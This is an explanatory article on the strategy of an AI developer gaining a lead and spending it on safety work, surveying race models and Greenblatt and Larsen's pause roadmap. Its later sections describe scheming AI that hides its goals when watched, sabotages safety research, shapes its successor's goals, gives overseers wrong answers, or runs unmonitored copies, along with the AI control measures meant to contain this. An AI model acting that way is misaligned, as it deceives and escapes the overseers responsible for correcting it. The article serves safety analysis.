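# Building a Lead in AI and Spending It on Safety Work

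## What it means to spend a lead on safety

Spending a lead is a strategy in which a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or a coalition of developers or countries, gets ahead of its rivals and then deliberately slows down, using the extra time to make its systems safe before anyone else can build systems as powerful. Writers also call this burning a lead, or cashing in part of one.

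A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are racing to build more capable AI systems, and the United States and China are competing over the same technology. Some researchers think that sufficiently powerful systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and that the work needed to prevent this is unfinished. A company that pauses development to do that work loses ground to companies that don't, but if it is far enough ahead, it can pause for a while and still be first.

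### The terms

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. The *leader* is the developer or coalition that is ahead, and the *follower* is its nearest rival. The *lead* is the number of months the follower would need, at its present pace, to match what the leader can do today. The leader *spends* its lead by progressing more slowly than it could, letting the gap shrink while safety work goes on.

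*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Older writing calls much the same task the control problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, defined as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Training, in which developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, does not solve this problem by itself. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, pointed out that penalties for dangerous behaviour may teach a system to hide it until people can no longer intervene. Making a system safe enough to sell could therefore take much less work, and different work, than making it actually safe. A lead is supposed to give developers time for the additional work.

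The *safety tax* is how much more time or computing power a safe system takes than an unsafe one, or how much worse it performs. Nobody knows how high it will be. Karnofsky found the situation nerve-wracking even if safety took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might not make that effort. Bostrom considered the case of a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The phrase has since entered ordinary use. For example, one chapter of the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* covers how Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, can compete despite the tax.

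*Automated AI research* means AI systems building better AI systems. It can speed up progress for whoever has it, and most versions of the plan assume that the leader will slow down at about the time automated research arrives. The *handoff* is when people let AI systems run most further AI development and safety work. A developer that wants to check its systems has a strong reason to do so before the handoff.

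### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early statement of the idea, almost in passing. Bostrom was asking whether the world would be safer if whole brain emulation, meaning software copies of scanned human brains, arrived before ordinary AI. He imagined a frontrunner in emulation six months ahead of its closest rival. If the first emulations were cooperative and patient, and ran 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, six undisturbed months would give them fifty thousand years of subjective time to work on the control problem. He did not conclude that the world should pursue emulation, and the numbers are illustrative. The example shows why a lead measured in months is hard to value, since its value depends on how much safety work the leader can do in that time.

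The same chapter of *Superintelligence* covers racing. Bostrom thought it desirable for a leader to know that it is leading, since it then has some margin for extra precautions, and undesirable for a laggard to know that it is behind, since it must then cut back on safety to have any hope of catching up. (The race model he relied on, from 2013, found that on balance more information makes the race worse.)

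In the 2017 paper he described what happens when there is no lead to spend. Suppose a control method takes six months to design, implement and test after the rest of the system is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose its place, and any influence over what happens next, to a less careful team. The more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

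Karnofsky compares the same predicament to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the racers. Cautious developers have to move fast enough that others' AI systems cannot overpower them, but slowly enough that they do not cause the disaster themselves. His longer companion piece, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, imagines a company called Magma that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and has between six months and two years to set up special safety measures.

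Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, applied the idea to relations between states in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, the leader is an American-led alliance of democracies and the follower is China. He wrote that the alliance could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead, "if necessary, to get safety right". He had in mind a delay of perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress driven by automated AI research. He thought this possible with a two-year lead, but if the lead were only two months, he saw no margin for safety and expected both sides to race as fast as they could.

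The words "if necessary" mean that Aschenbrenner was describing an option that a lead gives its holder, without committing anyone to use it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticized his forecast of how soon very powerful AI would arrive and thought its assumptions needed further scrutiny. However, the argument about leads does not depend on whether an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 or 2040.

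### The plan and its neighbours

Put together, the plan has three steps: gain a margin over the follower, slow down, and use the time for safety work.

A developer can gain a lead through better research, more computing power, or tighter security around its methods. But Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns in an essay on restraint in AI development that if everyone races ahead, including those who want a lead to spend on safety, nobody may gain much of one.

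The slowdown comes late in the plan because some of the safety work may not be possible earlier. If developers could solve the control problem in advance, on paper or on today's systems, they could do the work at any time. But Bostrom worried in 2017 that some necessary part of the solution might depend on the details of the finished system. Developers would then have to stop making the system smarter just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

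A developer can use its lead for more than alignment research. Karnofsky suggests that cautious developers also test systems for hidden dangerous behaviour and show other people the results, which might persuade rivals to be more careful. The leader also needs a plan for when its lead runs out, because the follower will then have equally powerful systems and may have done none of the safety work. Karnofsky proposed deploying safe systems widely to make it harder for dangerous ones to do harm. Bostrom suggested that a frontrunner might use its lead to bring about enough global coordination to prevent the launch of unsafe systems. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety norms and nonproliferation.

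Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject the plan at its third step. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website, answers "No." They argue that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that humanity normally solves such problems through a great deal of trial and error, for which there is no room here. If they are right, a few months' lead would help very little. Carlsmith shares much of their worry but disagrees about what to do with the time. He thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and hopes that AI systems can do much of the research, in which case even a short delay could allow a lot of work. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is and partly about whether anyone could trust AI systems to help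 with it.

Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead from other proposals to slow down by who has to act. A single developer can burn a lead alone, because it has enough room to slow down without falling behind. In a coordinated pause, several developers or countries slow down together under a treaty, a regulator or some other arrangement. This can last much longer than any one lead, but it needs agreement, ways of checking compliance, and a way to deal with those who refuse to join. Carlsmith adds that international versions tend to concentrate power over AI in whoever enforces them, a danger that applies less to a single company slowing down.

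Carlsmith gives a numerical example of why coordination might work anyway. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you have reason to rush too. If you expect it to hold back, you may well prefer to hold back, since rushing would add forty percentage points of extinction risk in return for a better position if humanity survives. Mutual rushing and mutual restraint can each be stable. Carlsmith says restraint fails if one side does not believe in the danger and rushes whatever the other does. Spending a lead is attractive against a rival like that, because it does not depend on the rival's beliefs or consent.

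A company that is not ahead can also stop on its own, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It might do this because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will take the same risk, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on others. It can keep publishing safety research that everyone can use. But the remaining developers pose the same danger as before, and the company gives up its place among them. A company that spends a lead on safety, by contrast, expects to keep its place, at least until the safety work is done.

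Waiting would do harm even if the leader had no rivals. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other disasters, some people would die during the delay who might have lived. Carlsmith puts an average person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, a year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

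### Ways of slowing down

The simplest way to spend a lead is a full stop, in which the leader halts work on more capable systems and puts its people on safety until it is satisfied or the follower catches up. Bostrom's six months of control work would be an example.

A slower pace keeps development going but leaves more time between generations of systems. Carlsmith leans toward this approach. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and would prefer safety standards at every new level of capability and a realistic way to meet them.

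The leader can also move staff and computing power from capability research to safety research. Aschenbrenner proposed devoting a large fraction of computing power to alignment during the intelligence explosion, as an alternative to a delay. This slows capability progress as a by-product, because chips that run alignment experiments are not training the next model. A leader may also accept the safety tax by running a system that is safer but less effective. Bostrom thought this might be necessary only until better methods removed the handicap.

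Delaying internal use is less obvious to outsiders. A developer may finish a system but keep it from its own researchers, or from the automated systems that write its code, until tests are complete. Once AI systems do much of AI research, this slows the developer down, because the newest model would have helped build its successor. It also keeps an untested system out of the developer's own operations, where it could do the most damage. In a *release delay*, by contrast, the developer withholds a finished model from the public while development continues, so the delay need not slow the leader at all.

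Finally, a leader that could pull away may choose to match the follower's pace, keeping its current lead but giving up the larger one it might have had. This only works if the leader has a fair idea of what the follower is doing, and it may not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that a project can race against a competitor that doesn't exist, and he thought that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close.

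### How much time a lead buys

People often measure a lead in units other than months, such as computing power (the chips a developer can use to train and run its systems), and these can mislead. A developer with three times its rival's chips will probably move faster, but it can still be behind if the rival started earlier or has better methods. Better methods can also substitute for chips. Aschenbrenner expected the West's advantage in algorithms to be worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger within a few years, but he also expected China to be able to steal that advantage unless laboratories improved their security. Advantages in chips or algorithms can create a lead in time, but the number of months depends on how quickly each side turns chips and ideas into better systems.

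A gap in scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, doesn't by itself show how many months ahead the leader is. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 50, the follower is five months behind if it gains two points a month, but two months behind if it gains five. When both score near 100, the test can't distinguish them at all, even if one is a year ahead on everything the test doesn't measure.

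When a plan consists of waiting, the lead is most usefully measured in time. The following calculation is simplified and does not come from the sources above. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of the follower, and the two progress equally fast at full speed. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of full speed and the follower does not slow down, the gap closes by 1 − *r* months each month, and the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

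In that time the leader has made *rL*/(1 − *r*) months' worth of progress. Subtract this from the months that have gone by and the remainder is *L*, whatever *r* is. For a lead of six months:

| Leader's speed | Months until the follower catches up | Progress the leader makes, in months at full speed | Total delay, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One quarter | 8 | 2 | 6 |
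| One half | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 24 | 18 | 6 |

A leader that slows gently has two years before the follower catches up, compared with six months if it stops completely, but either way it delays its own progress by six months. If it slows by moving people to safety work, the total amount of safety work is also the same, whether everyone moves for six months or half of them move for twelve. The choice affects when the leader spends the time and which systems it studies. Slowing gently gives more time for experiments that extra staff cannot speed up. Work that needs the most advanced systems may be better left for a full stop near the end. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his later work, Bostrom has come to favour something close to a late stop, moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing, perhaps for weeks to months, because he expects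 safety research to advance fastest when researchers first have the real system to examine.

The delay a lead allows depends on how fast each developer moves and how much of the lead the leader wants to keep. With a six-month lead, a leader that is naturally 50% faster than the follower gets six months of delay by stopping completely but twelve by running at half speed, because it still moves at three quarters of the follower's speed. A leader that wants to stay two months ahead throughout has only four months to spend. If automated AI research doubles the follower's pace, the six-month lead shrinks to three months before the leader slows down. The follower may also slow down when the leader does if it has been *drafting*, which means moving faster by copying, buying or learning from what the leader has already done. One way to draft is *distillation*, in which the follower trains its own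 model on the outputs of the leader's model.

Whether the plan could work therefore depends on three things that can't be settled by arithmetic. The first is how many months the safety work would take, which determines how large the lead must be. The second is whether a leader can keep a lead that large until it is needed. The third is whether a company or government would actually spend its lead while investors, generals or voters urged it to press ahead.

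## Formal models of a race with one competitor ahead

Whether a leader slows down depends partly on how it expects the follower to respond. Game theorists model such questions by specifying what each competitor wants and can do, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change while the others keep theirs. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this method to AI developers, and Bostrom relied on its race model in *Superintelligence*.

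### Racing to the precipice

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

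A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the follower by a gap Δ, the follower can win only by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues state the resulting equilibrium briefly, and the steps are filled in here. To beat a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must choose a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. The follower therefore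 does better by cutting safety to win when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

Take an enmity of 0.5. With a small gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times in five. If it tried for 0.6, the follower could win at just under 0.5 and expect a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for standing aside. With a large gap of 0.4, the leader can choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The same formula gives these chances of disaster at other levels of enmity:

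| Gap between leader and follower | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Because capability and safety share a scale, the gap is the lead as a fraction of the safety tax, the time that complete precautions take. If complete precautions took twelve months, a gap of 0.1 would be a lead of about five weeks, and a gap of 0.4 a lead of nearly five months. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take only as many months of precautions as it has months of lead, as simple arithmetic would suggest. At an enmity of 0.5, a six-month lead is enough for all twelve months of precautions. The follower could get in front only by skipping half of its own precautions, and it values that gamble no more than a rival's safe AI. The lead required therefore depends on how much the follower hates losing as well as on how long the safety work takes.

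### Why information and extra teams can hurt

The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on talent and resources rather than corner-cutting. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 0% chance of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when each team knows everyone's.

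A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in safety. A team that knows a rival is just ahead can win for certain with a small cut, and the rival, expecting this, cuts first. A leader that learns it is far ahead does take more care, but safety has a maximum, so the extra care in races with large gaps doesn't make up for the added risk in close ones. In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Whether it is higher when each team knows only its own capability or when all capabilities are public depends on enmity. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second.

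Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) is more favourable to openness. When states learn about their rivals, the one behind may give up if the gap is large, but both cut safety drastically if it is small. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins.

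Adding teams increases the danger by narrowing the gap between the best team and the second best. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random, that gap averages μ/(*n* + 1). When capabilities are public and μ and enmity are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. But when teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, so if μ is high, adding teams reduces the danger by making a weak winner less likely.

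### Followers that give up and followers that leapfrog

Economists modeled races with a leader in the 1980s, though the prize was a patent and there was no risk of disaster. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. A follower that expects to lose has no reason to pay for research, so the race becomes a monopoly. This depends on whether the follower can leapfrog the leader, which means becoming the firm with the shorter expected time to the discovery. Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied how followers become discouraged, using models in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress.

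If the follower gives up, the leader can work at whatever pace a monopolist would choose, which in AI would leave time for precautions. But if the leader slows down for long enough, its lead may shrink so much that the follower has reason to start again. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, even a long lead offers little security, so the leader has reason to keep racing. An AI follower might leapfrog by finding a better training method or by stealing the leader's, so a leader can't safely assume that its rivals will give up.

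### Followers that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. There are three levels of knowledge about the technology, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can use the technology at the full strength its knowledge allows, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Using full strength gives a state a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. The risk disappears at the third level, so both states have a reason to wait.

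If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is poor, the follower doesn't use its technology unless it catches up, so a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology has a decent chance of winning, the follower gambles on it immediately, and the leader may take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In that case a tie is safer. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on staying ahead, because a follower with good but inferior AI systems and a great fear of losing might act recklessly while the leader is being careful.

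In the model, the leader may also wait if the technology is risky enough. In one numerical example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and varied the risk of using the technology at full strength. Below about 17%, both states always used it at full strength. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower held off. Above about 20%, the leader held off as well. Waiting gives the follower time to catch up, and the leader accepts this only because it expects both sides to be careful once they are level. If it expected a reckless race after a tie, it would have more reason to use its advantage before then.

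In the same example, if researchers reduced the risk of full-strength use from 21% to 16%, both states would stop being cautious, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise. Stafford and colleagues think small safety improvements can backfire when they lead someone to use a technology that is still dangerous, but they don't conclude that safety research is harmful.

A leader might also trade some of its advantage for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range.

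### Leaders that pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer than the earlier models to describing a leader that spends its lead. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to the same maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed speed, slower than that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge covers. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

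The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. When the danger is low compared with the profit from going faster, the companies race, and neither would keep to a joint safe pace forever. When the danger is high, it can't be an equilibrium for both to race whatever happens, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria. In the restrained one, the follower races to catch up while the leader goes ahead to a chosen distance beyond the safety line and then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. (If safety is too far behind, the leader races on regardless.)

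Fudenberg and Koh give an intermediate example in which the leader starts exactly at the limit of what is safe, with a capability of 0.20 against the follower's 0.10. It slows to the speed of safety knowledge until the follower draws level. If the follower then slows too, both companies stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has gained a short safe period but lost its lead. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. This difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make a company that maximizes profit keep racing.

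Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose the follower sees the leader's systems only when they are released, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed. A company that secretly races for six months then gains three months on a rival that keeps to the safe pace. At intermediate levels of danger, both companies may keep to the safe pace only if the delay between building a system and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the time that new systems stay hidden from rivals.

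*Racing to Ruin* (2026), written a few weeks earlier by the same two economists, assumes that stopping is permanent. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a company would take it if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. The leader is therefore more cautious when its rival is far behind, though this follows partly from the model's assumption that a stronger rival never makes further progress less valuable. If the companies learn of a stop only after a delay, each wants to stop second. If they also have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster occurs.

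### A race with human players

These results assume that competitors calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The game follows earlier work by Han and others, including *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each round.

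Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and also paid more in every round, whatever the other company did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, but a setback could wipe out its earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

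Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A test of players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was imitation. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high. Players also chose Unsafe less when they were ahead and more when they were behind.

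The evidence for that last pattern, which supporters of spending a lead would hope to see, is weak. The analysis was unplanned, and the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also applies to cases where both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, so people who got ahead by cutting corners may not have relaxed at all. The setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and adopted more extreme strategies than people had.

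### Does building a lead cost more time than it gains?

A leader has to build its lead before it can spend it, and the effort may speed up everyone else. The essay *Against Racing to AGI* makes the broader case that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation offers most of the same benefits with much smaller risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

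*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives some formal support to the worry about speed. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the risk of catastrophe can rise or fall depending on the size of the market. Dividing the same total among more companies increases both the overall speed and the risk. A cautious company that enters the race hoping to lead it could therefore make things worse, while a merger of existing companies might create a lead without doing so.

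The plan gains time only if the lead is longer than the time by which building it brought the danger forward. Suppose, in a simplified example that is not from these papers, that the first dangerous system would arrive in 60 months without the cautious company. If the company joins the race, it could build one in 48 months, and its follower, which has also sped up, could do so in 54. If the leader spends its whole six-month lead, the dangerous system arrives in month 54 instead of month 60, because joining the race brought the danger forward by twelve months and spending the lead delayed it by only six.

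This counts every month equally, but Bostrom's case for a late pause implies that the last months are worth more. If a month at the end is worth three earlier ones, a six-month pause does as much for safety as eighteen earlier months, and the plan is a net gain even though the date has moved closer. In this example, the plan is a net gain only if a late month is worth more than two early ones.

Supporters also reply that other companies would race anyway. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarizes the usual argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". If other companies would have built the dangerous system in 51 months without the cautious company, then the cautious company has brought the danger forward by three months and gained six. This is a good reply when it is true, but every company in the race can make it and has an interest in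 believing it. At the intermediate levels of danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the belief can also be self-fulfilling, since companies that expect a race will race even though all of them would prefer to hold back.

### What the models assume

Models like these are useful for testing general claims. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for example, a larger lead does not always make a race safer. But the 2013 model assumes that a developer can gain a known amount of safety by giving up a known amount of speed, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the leader does. Their leader can wait for safety knowledge but can't produce more of it by reassigning researchers, though moving researchers to safety work is a large part of what the plan proposes.

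They also assume that both companies have the same maximum speed. Automated AI research could break that assumption, because a leader whose systems do the research might go faster the further ahead it gets. Slowing down would then set it back by more than the months it spends. All of these models treat a company or a country as one person with fixed goals, which leaves out investors, staff and voters.

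The models' greatest weakness is that nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, or how quickly the chance of a disaster grows as capability runs ahead of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the measure of danger is 0.9, and the leader prefers to keep racing against a rival that never slows down. If the measure were above 1, the leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

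## Estimates of how much time safety work would need

Nobody knows how many months of work it would take to make a very capable AI system safe, but a few researchers have published guesses, several of them by the same person. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ in how much people are willing to do about the danger and how much time that gives them. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy.

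Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and safety work gets about ten years. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a company as a whole does little, but a small team inside it works on safety with limited computing power. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort. Plan C is this strategy for one company, and Plan B is roughly the version for a country. Greenblatt thought people should put most of their effort into improving Plans C and D, which depend more on the staff and leaders of AI companies than on governments.

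### A plan for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, have worked out Plan C in an alignment roadmap. It accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, but it deals with the harder case in which they don't. In the roadmap, a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk, including slowing down for several months, but they are also inclined to press on and take large risks to win. The roadmap would also suit a government willing to regulate its own companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

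Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". In so few months, the company could not become very confident that its systems were safe, and it would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because letting a less careful rival catch up looked worse. The range of one to twelve months is a guess about how much time a leader will have, not a claim that this is enough. They also expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than they recommend.

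The plan has four phases. The first, preparation, has already started. It lasts until AI systems make AI research labour at least three times faster, or can do nearly all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. Until then, Greenblatt and Larsen think, the systems are too weak to endanger humanity directly or to speed up safety work very much.

In the second phase, the systems become capable enough that *scheming* is a serious worry, meaning that an AI secretly pursues its own goals while behaving well whenever people are watching. They also become very useful for safety research. The company keeps building better systems, but it surrounds them with safeguards and gets as much safety work out of them as it can. Researchers call these safeguards *AI control*, a narrower sense of "control" than in Bostrom's control problem, because they are meant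 to prevent a disaster even if the AI is scheming.

Greenblatt and Larsen worry most in this phase that an AI helping to build its successor could secretly shape the successor's goals. Their next concern is that AI systems could sabotage the safety research itself. A company that relies on its AI systems to judge whether AI systems are safe has to consider that they may deliberately give it wrong answers. An AI that managed to run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers would be in a good position to do either.

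The third phase is the pause, in which the company stops making its systems generally more capable and spends most of its lead. The pause ends with the handoff, and the fourth phase is everything after that.

### Why the pause comes late

The company would normally pause when its systems reach the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work, which Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H. An AI at this level is capable enough to take over AI research and technical safety work, perhaps after some further training on particular skills, but it may not be trustworthy. The pause is meant to make it trustworthy and to check that it is. The speed of AI research by then is very uncertain, and Larsen's 80% range is between 5 and 100 times faster than without AI help.

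The main reason for not pausing sooner is that AI help with safety work improves as the systems do, so each month of pause achieves more if it comes later. Safety work probably speeds up less than other AI research, because it is more conceptually confused and its results are harder to check. One of the roadmap's rough estimates puts the speed-up in safety research at the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. When AI research is going three times faster, safety research goes about 1.9 times faster, and a four-month pause would yield about eight months of safety work. When AI research is going fifteen times faster, safety research goes about 5.1 times faster, and the same pause would yield about twenty months. A later pause also lets researchers study systems closer to the dangerous ones, which is Bostrom's reason for preferring to stop late.

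The comparison leaves out the possibility that the follower is also speeding up. If a follower moves three times faster by the later date, it can close a four-month gap in about six weeks. At 5.1 times normal speed, those six weeks yield only about seven months of safety work, slightly less than the early pause would have given. Pausing late is clearly better only if the leader's rivals don't get much of the same acceleration, which depends on whether they can buy, copy or steal the systems that produce it.

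A late pause also means that the company runs increasingly capable and possibly scheming systems for longer before it stops. The company could instead pause once it can no longer be sure of controlling anything smarter. Greenblatt and Larsen considered this, and they expect that control will probably keep working somewhat past Min-H, though they aren't certain. If it fails earlier, they would still accept some risk of losing control before the pause in order to have more time at the highest capability level. Someone who thinks that risk is large, or that a disaster before the pause is as likely as one after it, should want the company to stop sooner.

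They make two exceptions. A company with an unusually large lead has time to stop both early and late. And if a company's security is so bad that China's progress depends mostly on stolen American models and methods, the company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down, because China slows down too. The best policy may then be for American companies to go only as fast as China would go on its own.

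Going past Min-H without handing off could also make sense if the company could reliably control smarter systems and its safety research were held up by the current systems' lack of ability. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this will be the case. They expect the delay to come from people, who must understand the research well enough to know that it is right, and smarter AI would not remove that delay.

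### What the company does during the pause

If the AI might be scheming, researchers can't simply test it and fix whatever goes wrong, because a schemer that recognizes a test will pass it. One method in the roadmap is to deliberately build AI systems with similar faults and test ways of detecting and removing the faults on them. The results may not carry over to a real schemer, especially if researchers trained the artificial one directly to misbehave. Finding and studying real schemers would give better evidence, but schemers try not to be found.

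Once researchers are reasonably sure that an AI isn't scheming, its behaviour in tests becomes more informative, but they still need tests for the right skills. AI systems do well where success is easy to measure, as in programming, and worse on open-ended questions of strategy or philosophy, where they can produce convincing nonsense. A system that will run a company's safety work needs to be good at those open-ended questions. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest giving AI systems problems that look uncheckable to the AI but that people can check afterwards. For example, an AI might try to rediscover unpublished results, or design a rocket without any trials, and people would then build the rocket to see whether it flies.

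All this work requires repeated cycles of testing and changing the system, and Greenblatt and Larsen list slow cycles as one way the plan could fail. They think building the tests may be most of the difficulty. A company can build some of them in advance, so good preparation partly substitutes for a longer lead. Preparing also requires much less sacrifice, because the company doesn't yet have to stop doing anything.

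The length of the pause would depend on what researchers found. Signs of scheming would be a reason to continue it, as would slow progress in preparing for the handoff. A rival catching up quickly would be a reason to end it.

### Keeping part of the lead for after the handoff

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny would also leave strategic decisions and outside dangers, such as careless rivals, to the AI systems after the handoff. They think it is safest to hand off to systems only slightly above the minimum capability required. People would keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern the world in the long run, and the systems would remain open to human correction. They hope that if the first AIs are trustworthy and wise enough, each generation will make its successors more so.

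The company can't use up its whole lead checking its AI systems before it hands over to them, because they will then face the same problem that the company did. They have to build more capable successors and make sure those are aligned, which takes time. If a careless rival is only a few days behind, even well-aligned AIs must either rush or let the rival go first.

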